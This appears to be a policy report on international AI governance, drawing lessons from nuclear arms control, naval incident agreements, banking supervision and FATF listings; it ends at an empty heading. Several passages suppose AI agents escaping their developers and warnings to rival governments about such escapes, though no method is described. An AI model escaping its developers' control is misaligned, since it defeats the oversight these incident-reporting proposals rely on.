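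The two countries were also still in dispute over the technology. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship could support. He thought China was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up, which made both sides wary of cooperation. VOA reports that he still saw some value in the dialogue as a way to build confidence.

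### Cooperation without general trust

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, urgent messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed on a direct link, which they opened at the end of August. It was a teletype line, and each side wrote in its own language to reduce the risk of a hasty mistranslation. Operators sent test messages around the clock so that both sides knew the line worked.

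President Johnson used the Washington–Moscow hotline during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship in the Mediterranean, he told Moscow that the aircraft leaving American carriers were going to investigate. Soviet commanders could check this by watching the aircraft, so their leaders did not have to trust Johnson in general, and he did not have to reveal anything secret.

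The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 went further. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close range, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement required commanders to keep a safe distance, signal their intentions, and not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s.

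The agreement did not limit the size or weapons of either fleet, so neither side had to give up a military advantage. Crews could also see breaches for themselves. If a Soviet ship came too close, the American crew could photograph it, and naval officers could discuss the evidence without involving their countries' leaders.

A similar agreement on AI could require each country to keep its developers from testing agents on the other's networks, to warn the other when an agent escapes, and to send technical staff to a yearly review. These promises would be fairly easy to describe and would not limit anyone's research.

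The naval precedent is harder to apply to AI because private companies run most AI agents, whereas navies commanded the ships involved. When two ships nearly collided, both crews also knew about it, but an AI developer may be the only one who knows that its agent has escaped. The precedent therefore fits incidents that cross a border much better than failures inside a laboratory.

A simple calculation shows how a warning can be useful even from a rival. Suppose a country suffers an AI attack that came from the other country, and at first sees a 30 percent chance that it was an accident. The other government sends a warning after 90 percent of accidents. It also lies about 40 percent of its deliberate attacks by calling them accidents. If a warning arrives, the chance of an accident is

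(0.3 × 0.9)/(0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.27/0.55, or about 49 percent.

Now suppose that a warning counts only if it arrives before the victim notices anything and includes the details needed to stop the attack. An attacker who sent such a warning would ruin its operation, so it might send false warnings for only 5 percent of its attacks. The chance that an incident was an accident, given a warning, rises to 0.27/0.305, or about 89 percent. These inputs are invented, but they show that early and detailed warnings are believable because attackers have a strong reason not to fake them.

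An attack that arrives without a warning then looks more suspicious, because with the same figures only about 4 percent of such attacks would be accidents. But a government cannot warn anyone about an accident its own developer has hidden. If developers concealed half of all accidents, the true figure would be about 20 percent, and a victim who assumed that the other government knew about every accident would blame it for many attacks it had not ordered. This is a strong reason for the two countries to require reports from their companies before they rely on the channel. The reporting duty that Trump's AI task force announced in October would help if the government enforces it.

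The channel also depends on both governments being willing to answer. In August 2022, China cancelled several military talks with the United States to protest against US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China has tended to treat such contact as a sign of good relations and to feel free to withdraw it, while the Cold War examples worked because both sides kept talking when relations were bad. An AI channel would be more reliable if technical staff ran it and the two governments agreed in advance to keep it open during disputes.

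### A small standing body that is still divided

The UN Security Council has many of the features that critics of the summits want. It has only fifteen members, it can meet at any hour, and its diplomats know one another well. The United States and China are both permanent members. Yet when the Council discussed AI in September 2026, it did not settle who would be in charge in an emergency, as the former OECD official observed in IPS Journal.

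A longer discussion might not have helped, because Washington and Beijing disagree about whether the UN should have this job at all. Either can veto a binding Security Council decision, as can Britain, France and Russia.

The Council still gives rivals a place to talk when they have no other, and its members sometimes agree on terrorism or the spread of weapons. But it is poor evidence that a small permanent body will reach agreement if its members keep meeting. A mixed AI forum would also include the United States and China, and would start with the same argument about who should decide.

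### Could another country mediate?

A mediator can give rivals a place to meet, prepare technical drafts that neither has to defend as its own, and pass along proposals that a government would be embarrassed to make openly, but it cannot make the rivals willing to agree.

Switzerland is a natural host. The 1963 hotline agreement came out of talks in Geneva, the 2024 talks on AI took place there, and the next AI summit will bring delegations back in June 2027. A private meeting beside that summit would attract little notice. Singapore could contribute more technical work, since its institute has helped lead the network's joint tests. In 2025, Singapore also brought together researchers from American and Chinese institutions to agree on priorities for safety research. Because it belongs to the network and has good relations with China, it could explain testing methods to Chinese experts without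 revealing its partners' secrets.

Britain has the most ambitious plan. Prime Minister Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at its leaders' summit on 27–28 November 2027, slightly earlier than the December date Gill gave. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards: humans should be able to spot problems in AI systems and intervene, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should assess how companies manage those risks, and the public should share in the benefits.

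The G20 includes both the United States and China and is much smaller than the UN. Britain's institute has expertise to offer and plans to publish proposed technical standards before the Miami G20 summit in December 2026. Burnham quoted a letter from the institute saying that AI capabilities could outpace the ability to control them, although this was highly uncertain. He acknowledged that the world could not wait a year for the leaders to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

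The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* cites a comparison in The Guardian to Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister who mediated between Kennedy and Khrushchev. Macmillan led an American ally, so the comparison suggests that a mediator doesn't have to be neutral. But Britain had its own nuclear weapons and signed the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, whereas in AI today it depends on American companies for the models its institute most needs to examine.

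China has reasons to doubt Britain as well. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reports that in November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of an AI-powered attack on the country's critical infrastructure within two years, and said China was probably the best equipped to carry one out. The warning may be right, and it gives Britain a strong interest in talking to Beijing, but it also makes Britain look like a party to the dispute.

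Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help middle powers cooperate. Such cooperation could help win the American and Chinese support that Chatham House considers essential to Britain's G20 plans, because both governments would give more weight to a position shared by several countries than to a British one. According to a Politico report summarised in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, people close to the British plan already speak of something like a "coalition of the willing". Politico expected Burnham to avoid any substantial move in Miami and start private talks instead.

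Independent assessment is likely to be the hardest of Burnham's four safeguards to negotiate. The Trump administration might accept it if American auditors did the work under American law, but China would then have to trust their findings. Chinese auditors would raise the same problem for the United States. Britain could propose common audit rules and let each country's auditors publish in the same format, with Singaporean or Swiss experts checking a sample. If Washington refused even that, Burnham would have to choose between a compact without independent checks and one without the United States.

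## What do nuclear and arms-control bodies show?

Small groups wrote the most useful nuclear rules, but those rules mattered because many other countries adopted them. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in private, then made concessions so that others would sign. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began as seven governments meeting in secret, and one reluctant member held it back for years. The Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016 are the best evidence that large meetings can work, because about fifty countries took part and helped remove or secure tons of material that terrorists could have used in a bomb.

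### How two rivals wrote a treaty for everyone

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in March 1970, recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections by the Vienna-based International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

An eighteen-nation committee in Geneva negotiated the text. Each Cold War bloc had five seats, and eight went to neutral or non-aligned countries, including India, Brazil, Mexico and Sweden. The committee decided by consensus, and the United States and the Soviet Union were its permanent co-chairs. Timerbaev (1999), one of the Soviet negotiators, explains in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* that the co-chairs first agreed on proposals between themselves, consulting allies and the more influential non-aligned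 governments as they did so, and then took the proposals to the committee.

The main dispute in 1966 was over a plan for NATO members to own a nuclear force jointly, which Moscow feared would give West Germany access to the bomb. That July, Washington told its negotiator Adrian Fisher to try out new wording on his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin, "on a personal basis", so that neither government would be committed. It dropped the phrase that had caused the deadlock, which referred to groups of states. Roshchin thought the new wording was a step forward but not enough.

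In September the two foreign ministers, Dean Rusk and Andrei Gromyko, set up a working group, which met in an American delegate's room at the Waldorf-Astoria in New York until almost Christmas. One option the group considered was a ban on transferring nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", and the final treaty uses those words. This wording ruled out a jointly owned NATO force without mentioning NATO, but still allowed NATO members to discuss nuclear plans together.

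Privacy helped, but Timerbaev gives most of the credit to a shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, which kept the talks going while the United States was at war in Vietnam. The Soviet foreign ministry had warned that ten countries, including West Germany, could soon begin making such weapons. Timerbaev was defending his own work, but it is hard to see why two enemies would have spent months on the wording of two articles without that shared interest.

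In August 1967 the co-chairs presented an incomplete draft, which Johnson (1967) announced in *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*. Over the next nine months, the other countries obtained several changes.

| Draft | What countries without nuclear weapons obtained |
|---|---|
| August 1967 | A right to peaceful nuclear technology, but no text on inspections and no binding promise of disarmament |
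| January 1968 | An article on inspections, a duty to negotiate on disarmament in good faith, and a term of 25 years instead of an unlimited one |
| March 1968 | A promise to negotiate an end to the nuclear arms race "at an early date", and review conferences every five years if most members want them |
| May 1968, at the UN General Assembly | Stronger wording on sharing nuclear equipment and materials, especially with developing countries |

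Mexico had proposed making disarmament talks a duty, and Sweden asked for the earlier date. According to the records of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, the Swedish delegate, Alva Myrdal, expressed relief that the co-chairs had finally agreed on a complete text, but she still submitted amendments. Timerbaev writes that non-nuclear states would have refused to forgo nuclear weapons without the promise on disarmament. They did not get a date for disarmament, and the treaty did not guarantee that the nuclear powers would defend them.

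The UN General Assembly endorsed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. India sat on the negotiating committee throughout but refused to join, rejecting the treaty as unfair to countries without the bomb. France and China did not join until 1992.

Of the ten countries on the Soviet list, only India and Israel are known or widely believed to have built and kept nuclear weapons, and neither signed the treaty. The other eight all joined. The treaty was not the only cause of their restraint, since American protection gave West Germany and Japan another reason to go without. But it let each of the eight give up the option knowing that its neighbours were doing the same and that inspectors would check.

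The review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) resemble the AI summits in that they have many participants, any of whom can block the final text. Only four of the ten conferences between 1975 and 2022 ended with an agreed final document, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026). Yet the treaty stayed in force after each failure, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Members keep their treaty duties even when a conference fails, whereas the AI summits have left governments with no such duties.

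The United States and China could copy the method by privately drafting a definition of an AI incident and then letting other countries propose amendments. They would need to want an agreement as much as Washington and Moscow wanted to keep nuclear weapons from West Germany and others. They would also need something to offer in return, such as access to computing power.

### The technical committee behind the treaty

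The treaty requires exporters to insist on inspections when they sell equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing or producing nuclear material, but does not define those words. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen supplier states met informally in Vienna under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, to draw up a list of such equipment. The states accepted no new legal obligation. Each declared to the others that it would apply the list through its own export laws, and most also informed the IAEA. Every April they exchanged confidential reports on what they had sold to countries outside the treaty.

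The Zangger Committee still exists and has 39 members, including the United States, Russia and China. Its own account, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book, describes how it has added detail to its list as technology changed. Members expanded the section on gas centrifuges in 1984 and last amended the list in November 2025. The broad treaty created the duty, and the small committee has kept the duty's technical meaning up to date for half a century. AI governance could divide the work the same way, with a broad agreement to report serious incidents and a small group of testing experts to maintain the definition of a serious incident.

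The committee was less useful against countries that wanted know-how, because its list covered equipment but not technology. France, an important exporter, was not a member and had refused to sign the treaty. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied and that used heavy water from the United States.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state, chose a "low visibility" meeting of the most advanced nuclear countries over a large public conference of exporters, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). His advisers had offered him both options, and they expected a small meeting to be easier to manage and more likely to reach consensus. Seven governments met in London in April 1975: the United States, Britain,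 Canada, France, Japan, West Germany and the Soviet Union.

France was the hardest to persuade. Its diplomats feared being part of a "cartel" of nuclear countries, or being outvoted and made to look irresponsible. West Germany and Japan were unlikely to take part without France, so Kissinger accepted France's conditions that the group would decide by consensus, keep its meetings confidential and not apply new rules to existing contracts. A French official predicted that this would produce the lowest common denominator, and the American negotiator, George Vest, replied that this was the nature of such activities.

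The exporting countries agreed on guidelines within seven months. Exporters would require buyers to promise not to make nuclear explosives, to guard the material and to accept IAEA inspections of what they had bought. The exporters would also show restraint in selling technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Vest told Kissinger that the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing a bomb by itself.

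The group could not agree on full-scope safeguards, under which a country buying one reactor must let inspectors into all its nuclear sites. Canada wanted this rule in 1975. Britain and the Soviet Union jointly proposed it in 1977 and won the support of most delegations except the French, according to the archive summary *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912* (2023). West Germany, which had a large nuclear deal with Brazil, was also opposed. The Soviet Union was closer to Britain on this question than France was, so the split had little to do with the Cold War.

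By September 1977 the French and the Soviets were both threatening to leave the group. The French did not want to attend more meetings at which everyone criticised them, and the Soviets were ready to give up on the group as hopeless. In *Nuclear Suppliers Meeting* (1977), a confidential State Department telegram, American diplomats described keeping the group together as one of their main goals. They had also insisted that new members needed unanimous approval, so that nobody could block stricter rules by bringing in countries that opposed them.

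Secrecy had helped bring France in, but by 1977 it had led developing countries to suspect a secret cartel and made the Dutch and the Swedes uneasy. According to the telegram, outsiders may have imagined decisions more restrictive than the real ones. The group therefore gave its guidelines to the IAEA, which published them in February 1978. The group then stopped meeting for thirteen years.

The guidelines remained in use, but the members did not update them together. In 1978 and 1979, British officials discovered that Pakistan's A. Q. Khan network was trying to buy electrical inverters for its uranium centrifuges. Inverters also have ordinary industrial uses, and the group's list did not cover such dual-use goods, so American diplomats had to ask other governments one by one to stop particular sales. The members started meeting again in 1991, after the Gulf War revealed the scale of Iraq's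 secret nuclear programme. In 1992 they adopted full-scope safeguards and a separate list of dual-use goods.

The group had 15 members when it failed to agree on full-scope safeguards in 1977. By June 1993, soon after it had adopted them, it had 29, according to the archive summary *Page 91 from FCO 177-1350* (2023). A smaller group therefore does not always reach deeper agreements. The 15 governments that had disagreed in 1977 no longer did, because Iraq had frightened the exporters and France and Germany had changed their own export policies, and the additional members did not prevent an agreement.

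Today the group has 48 members and much more of the regular activity that advocates of a standing forum want. A presentation by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) describes a yearly plenary, a consultative group, and separate meetings for technical experts, for licensing officials and for exchanging information. Members can change the control lists every year. The group has no inspectors of its own and relies on the IAEA to check how buyers use what they import.

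In September 2008 the group, then with 45 members, made an exception that let members sell India nuclear material and equipment for civilian sites under IAEA inspection, although India had nuclear weapons, had not joined the treaty and would not open its military sites to inspectors. According to the archive summary *India NSG Exemption* (2008), India had promised to separate its civilian sites from its military ones, tighten its export controls and not pass on enrichment or reprocessing technology. It also continued its moratorium on nuclear tests.

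Supporters could argue that the deal brought more of India's nuclear industry under inspection. Manmohan Singh, India's prime minister, welcomed the end of the country's decades of isolation. Critics replied that the deal rewarded a country for staying outside the treaty, and weakened the case for giving up the bomb in return for civilian technology, as other countries had done. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, accused the United States of putting strong pressure on six governments that had opposed the exemption.

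The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records that members adopted the American proposal by consensus. Any of the six could have vetoed it, but a veto is less useful to a country that can't risk offending the one asking for its vote. France had used the consensus rule successfully in 1975 because Kissinger needed France in the group. A trusted AI forum would probably work the same way. Washington could block a rule it disliked, while a smaller member would find it hard to block an exemption Washington wanted.

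The suppliers were able to reach an agreement because they started with a small group, and the involvement of Moscow and Washington made it valuable. Even with so few members, the group agreed on too little in its first years to survive as a permanent body. Regular meetings mattered most after 1991, when members had a list of dual-use goods to maintain.

### The Nuclear Security Summits

In a speech in Prague in April 2009, Barack Obama proposed to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. He invited leaders to Washington a year later, and 47 countries took part. Further summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016, each with more than fifty countries. Their subject, how to keep highly enriched uranium and plutonium away from terrorists, was much narrower than that of the AI summits.

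Each summit produced a fairly general communiqué by consensus. Most of the practical work came from individual countries' promises. Before each meeting, the host's officials encouraged governments to bring a specific pledge, such as giving up the uranium in an old research reactor. Officials from the participating countries met several times between summits to prepare. At each summit, leaders reported on what they had done since the last one, so a president who had failed to remove uranium as promised would have to explain why to fifty others.

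Ukraine is the best example. At the first Nuclear Security Summit, it promised to give up all its highly enriched uranium before the second. It sent away 234 kilograms, finishing in March 2012, days before leaders met in Seoul for the second summit. This was enough for several bombs, since the IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as its rough measure of what one requires. Russia took the material back, and the United States helped pay for the move and for a new research facility in Ukraine. When Russia seized Crimea and war began in eastern Ukraine two years later, the country had no bomb-grade uranium left.

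The joint pledges that diplomats called "gift baskets" began in Seoul. A country wrote a promise that went beyond the communiqué, and any other country could sign it. Countries that objected could not stop the rest from signing. In The Hague, 35 countries promised to bring the IAEA's security guidelines into their own rules and to invite outside experts to review their arrangements. The IAEA later circulated the text to all its members, and China and India joined.

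Gift baskets address the problem with consensus described earlier, in which the least willing government sets the level for everyone. They let a summit produce a weak common text alongside several stronger promises from smaller groups. The companies' safety commitments in Seoul in 2024 worked in a similar way, but governments at the AI summits have not yet used the method to commit themselves to security duties with deadlines.

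When the last summit closed in April 2016, Obama said that countries had removed or secured more than 3.8 tons of highly enriched uranium and plutonium from over 50 facilities in 30 countries. He estimated that this was enough for more than 150 nuclear weapons. By then, 24 countries held at least a kilogram of such material, down from 32 in 2012, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit.

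Some of these removals would have happened without the summits, since American and Russian programmes to recover uranium from research reactors had begun years earlier. The summit deadlines probably brought many forward, though, because governments often finished removals shortly before a summit. The amount removed was only about 0.2 percent of the world's stock of roughly 1,900 tons, most of which was in military hands and largely off the agenda. But a lightly guarded university reactor is an easier target for thieves than a military base, so the removals reduced the danger by more than their weight suggests.

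In the largest pledge of the 2010 summit, American and Russian ministers signed an update to an agreement under which each country would dispose of 34 tons of plutonium from its weapons programme, far more than all the summit removals combined. Russia suspended the agreement in October 2016. Public pressure from fifty leaders could speed up work that Russia supported, but the work still needed Russia's consent.

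Russia had already stayed away from the final summit. It announced in 2014, the year it annexed Crimea, that it would not take part in the preparations. It complained that the hosts had too much control and that a limited group of countries was trying to instruct the IAEA and other organisations with wider membership. Russia also ended most of its joint work with the United States on securing nuclear sites in Russia, which had the world's largest stock of weapons-usable material. The smaller countries kept their promises, but the summits lost influence over Russia, where security mattered most.

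Some of the work continued after the last summit in 2016. An amendment extending an existing treaty to cover the protection of nuclear sites and of material used inside a country took effect that May, after a long campaign at the summits to get enough countries to ratify it. Around forty governments formed a contact group whose officials still meet, and the IAEA organises ministerial conferences on nuclear security. Ghana gave up its last highly enriched uranium in 2017 and Nigeria did so in 2018. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative reported in 2020 that progress had slowed considerably, and in 2023 that security was getting worse in many countries.

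This record supports a limited case for AI summits. Large meetings can produce results if the subject is narrow, officials keep working between meetings, each government brings a promise that others can check, and a rich host helps pay. The AI summits have had few of these features. The nuclear summits had all of them and still needed permanent bodies to take over, but none of those bodies could give a president a reason to act by a particular date.

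### A standing body that its members can block

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is a small permanent body that rivalry has weakened. Its 42 members coordinate export controls on conventional weapons and on dual-use goods such as advanced electronics. The members include the United States, most of its allies and Russia, but not China. They update the lists of controlled items each year by consensus and apply them through national law.

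Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has held up proposed updates. Members cannot expel it, because expulsion also requires consensus. The United States and several allies have responded with matching controls of their own. In 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers and some equipment for making advanced chips, with easier terms for countries that had adopted equivalent rules. The allies can still act together, but their rules do not bind Russia, and other members have no common list to copy.

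The arrangement has also shown how hard it is to control software by listing it. In 2013 its members added tools related to "intrusion software", programs that get past a computer's defences. Security researchers objected that the wording could stop them from sharing flaws across borders to get them fixed. In 2017 the members added exceptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. A list of dangerous AI capabilities would face the same difficulty, because institutes need to exchange the findings that attackers want.

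### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Nuclear inspectors can measure the material they are protecting. Suppose a plant has 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 35, which should leave 105. If inspectors find only 97, then 8 kilograms are missing, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. The principle is simple because removing plutonium leaves less at the plant, though measurement errors make this harder in practice.

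The same check would miss the theft of an AI model, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place for an inspector to find. The removals that were the nuclear summits' main achievement also have no equivalent for models that have already spread, since nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model.

Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in who owns them. Governments built and controlled the nuclear weapons programmes, so when the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to transfer weapons, they were promising to restrain themselves. Private companies develop most frontier AI, so a government has to pass a law or pressure them before it can make a similar promise. This difference is smaller for exports, because nuclear companies also wanted sales. In 1975, Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, complained to Kissinger about the influence of "crass business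 interests".

Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the comparison still works for the chips used to train frontier models. Chips are physical objects, and the most advanced ones are very expensive and rare. Each type of dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Belfield proposes that the countries that make these chips sell them only to countries that regulate frontier AI and accept checks. Like the suppliers' guidelines, this arrangement could begin with a few governments.

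Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be less convincing if developers learned to train powerful models with much less computing power, or to spread the work over many small sites. Countries without access might also call it unfair, as many did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and China already objects to American chip controls. Counting chips shows where someone could train a large model, but not whether the finished model is dangerous or who has a copy. Nuclear-style checks are therefore better suited to the period before and during training than to the period after a model leaks or its developer releases it.

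AI inspection rules would also need to be written faster than the nuclear ones were. The IAEA began work in 1957 but did not complete the standard agreement for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty until the early 1970s. That delay did not make the rules obsolete, because uranium and plutonium still behaved in the same way. AI rules that took as long to write would apply to models that nobody had used for a decade.

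## What do financial, cyber and environmental bodies show?

Small groups of rich countries wrote the main international rules on bank capital and money laundering. Most of the world adopted them, because ignoring them made it harder to do business with banks in New York or London. Cyber diplomacy has no similar way to put pressure on countries. Small expert groups and a group open to all states endorsed much the same rules, but governments went on attacking one another's networks. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, was open to every state from the start. It became universal and effective because it combined trade penalties for non-members with money for poorer members.

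### The Basel Committee

On 26 June 1974, German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank in Cologne, at 4:30 p.m., when it was 10:30 a.m. in New York. Several banks had already paid Herstatt in Deutsche marks that day and never received the dollars they expected in exchange.

At the end of 1974, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a set of rich economies, created a committee of banking supervisors. It works from Basel, at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Charles Goodhart, an economist who wrote a history of the committee's early years, explains that the governors were mainly worried about the failure of the German bank Herstatt, the turmoil in currency markets, and whether capital would keep flowing between countries. The committee first met in February 1975 and has met three or four times a year since, according to BIS's *History of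 the Basel Committee*.

Its members began with a modest agreement on how a bank's home and host countries should share the supervision of its foreign branches. In the 1980s, when a debt crisis in Latin America threatened banks with large losses, they moved on to capital, the owners' money in a bank, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer. No government wanted to demand more capital alone, because its banks would lose business to foreign competitors. In January 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a common standard. Japan and others then came to an agreement, partly because the two countries might apply their standard to foreign banks in their markets. The Group of Ten approved a shared rule in July 1988.

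Under that rule, known as Basel I, a bank's capital had to equal at least 8 percent of its assets, weighted by risk, which a supervisor in any country could calculate. For example, a bank might have lent $100 million to companies, $100 million to home buyers and $100 million to the governments of rich countries. The committee weighted these loans at 100, 50 and 0 percent, so the weighted total was $150 million and the bank needed at least $12 million of capital.

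The rule had no legal force even for the committee's members, who had to write it into their own laws. Yet virtually every country with internationally active banks adopted it, according to the BIS. A bank that fell short could expect regulators to object if it wanted to open a branch in New York, and wary lenders now had a simple number for comparing banks. From 1999 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank also used the committee's principles of good supervision when assessing countries' financial systems.

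Non-members had some say in those principles. Supervisors from offshore centres and other countries outside the Group of Ten helped write a 1996 report on cross-border banking, which officials from 140 countries endorsed, and took part in drafting the principles in 1997. But the committee did not admit China, India, Brazil and other large emerging economies until 2009. By then, many countries had followed a capital rule for about twenty years without having a vote on it. The committee now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions.

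By then the financial crisis had exposed serious mistakes in the rules. The committee had allowed banks to use their own models to measure some of their risks, first in 1996 and more widely in 2004. Banks entered the crisis with too much debt and too few assets they could sell quickly, and at its height many investors stopped believing the capital ratios that banks reported. The committee's later reforms, Basel III, require banks to hold more capital and limit how far their own models can reduce the requirement. Because so many countries had copied the earlier rules, they shared the same weaknesses. A small AI forum could repeat the mistake, since AI developers now write their own safety frameworks and largely judge their own models against them.

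The Basel Committee did not systematically review whether each member had turned the latest standards into national rules until 2012. In 2014 its reviewers rated the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, but the committee could do little more than publish the result.

The former OECD official writing in IPS Journal thinks the Basel Committee works because its members do roughly the same job in their own countries, and sees no equivalent for AI. Few countries have an AI ministry, and those ministries cannot investigate or punish companies. The AI security institutes come closest, since their staff do similar work. But most institutes can only ask a developer for access, whereas a bank supervisor can order a bank to raise capital or shut it down. If the institutes' directors agreed on a rule, they would still need another authority in their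 own countries to enforce it.

### The Financial Action Task Force

G7 leaders created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their Paris summit in July 1989 because drug traffickers were moving enormous profits through ordinary banks. The UN had estimated worldwide drug proceeds at $300 billion for 1987. The leaders set FATF's task and left the details to officials. FATF's thirtieth-anniversary history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), lists sixteen founding members: the G7 countries, the European Commission, and eight other countries with relevant experience or concerns, including Switzerland and Luxembourg.

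Within a year, the officials had agreed on 40 recommendations, which the FATF has revised several times. Under the current version, countries should criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing. Banks should find out who really owns the money they handle and report suspicious transactions to a national office, which passes useful leads to the police.

The members then began to check one another. In 1991 each reported on its own progress, and that September France, Sweden and Britain volunteered to let experts from other members examine them. By 1993 nearly every member had made laundering drug money a crime. A country under review has a reason to block an unflattering report, so the OECD's anti-bribery convention lets members approve one by "consensus minus one", without the reviewed country's agreement, according to IPS Journal.

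The FATF reached the rest of the world through nine regional bodies instead of admitting everyone. These bodies, from the Caribbean to Central Africa, endorsed the recommendations and evaluate their own members by the FATF's method. Together they cover more than 200 jurisdictions, although only about 40 governments and regional organisations belong to the FATF itself.

Public listing gave non-members a strong reason to comply. The FATF began naming countries with weak controls in 2000 and now keeps two lists. Countries on the "grey list" have serious weaknesses but have agreed to a plan to fix them. The FATF asks all governments to make banks take extra care with countries on the "black list" and, in the worst cases, to apply countermeasures (FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*). After the changes of October 2026, the grey list had 18 names and the black list had three: Iran,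 North Korea and Myanmar.

Côte d'Ivoire's case shows how a country gets off the grey list. The FATF listed it in October 2024 over weaknesses in its controls, and the government agreed to a plan covering bank supervision, investigations and information sharing. In June 2026 the FATF decided that the country had substantially completed the plan. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) reports that inspectors then visited to see whether the reforms were working and would last, and that the FATF removed the country from the list on 30 October.

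The FATF cannot fine anyone, and its lists do not bind banks directly. American banks' duties come from American law, as National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains. But banks use the lists to judge risk, so a company in a grey-listed country may face more questions, longer delays and higher costs when it sends money abroad. Because banks react on their own, the countries with the largest banks do not need to threaten anyone. Writing for the IMF in 2021, the economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced the capital flowing into a country by 7.6 percent of its GDP on average.

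Most listed countries make reforms. By October 2024, the FATF had publicly identified 112 countries and jurisdictions, and 85 of them had made the reforms it wanted, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence unit. Israel and Russia were on the first list in 2000 and later became FATF members.

But passing the required laws is easier than catching launderers. In the early 2000s the FATF found that many countries had taken what it called a "tick-box approach", with good laws but supervisors who didn't check whether banks obeyed them. So since 2013 it has also rated results against eleven goals, such as making good use of financial intelligence. These ratings are much worse. By 2019, no country had achieved the top rating for stopping criminals from hiding behind companies and trusts. In the world's least developed countries, 84 percent of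 the ratings for results were at the lowest level, the FATF's president said in October 2026 (The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*). Reforms can also fade. Iraq returned to the grey list in June 2026, eight years after leaving the monitoring process, according to Shafaq News' *Global financial watchdog returns Iraq to financial crime list*.

Listed states have complained that powerful countries sit in judgment on weaker ones. None of the fifteen jurisdictions on the first list was a member of the FATF. In 2016 the United States received the lowest possible grade for its rules on disclosing who owns companies, but it was not listed. The FATF can partly answer this complaint. A country normally needs many bad grades to face a listing review, and the FATF has since grey-listed members such as Türkiye and South Africa. Pakistan, which was on the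 grey list from 2018 to 2022, accused India of using the process against it. In 2021 India's foreign minister reportedly told members of his party that their government had helped keep Pakistan on the list, and Pakistan took this as proof.

Banks sometimes overreact to the lists and the rules behind them by dropping whole groups of customers instead of checking each one. Charities and migrants sending money home can lose their accounts this way, although the FATF advises against it. A poor country may also have to hire financial investigators when it would rather hire teachers. In October 2026, FATF members agreed to introduce assessments tailored to countries with little capacity, so that these countries can start with the most important reforms (The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026)).

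The FATF is gradually giving outsiders more of a voice. FATF (2026) reports that Jamaica and Nigeria, which belong only to regional bodies, now take part in its meetings as individual countries, and that the heads of the regional bodies joined a new advisory group in June 2026. Its main meetings had grown to about 700 delegates by 2019, so it is no longer a small forum. It suspended Russia in 2023, whereas the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot expel Russia.

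### Small and open groups in the UN's cyber talks

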